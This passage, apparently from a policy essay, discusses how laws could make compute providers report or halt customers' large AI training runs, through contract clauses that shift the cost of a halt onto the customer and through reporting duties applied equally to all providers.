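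The law could also require every large rental contract to make the customer keep paying if the government halts its training run. The customer would then bear most of the cost of its own violation, and the provider would lose nothing by obeying. This would be fairer than making CoreWeave's lenders pay for OpenAI's decision, although a customer that went bankrupt would still leave its provider with idle chips.

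Giving all competitors the same duties would do the most to protect a provider from losing business. A developer can't punish Oracle for reporting it by moving to Microsoft if Microsoft has to send the same report. The duties would need to cover neoclouds, foreign providers and companies that train on their own chips, because any group left out could attract developers by promising not to report them. With the same duties everywhere, a provider could truthfully tell an important customer that any other provider would have stopped it too. A provider might still be lenient with a developer it partly owned.
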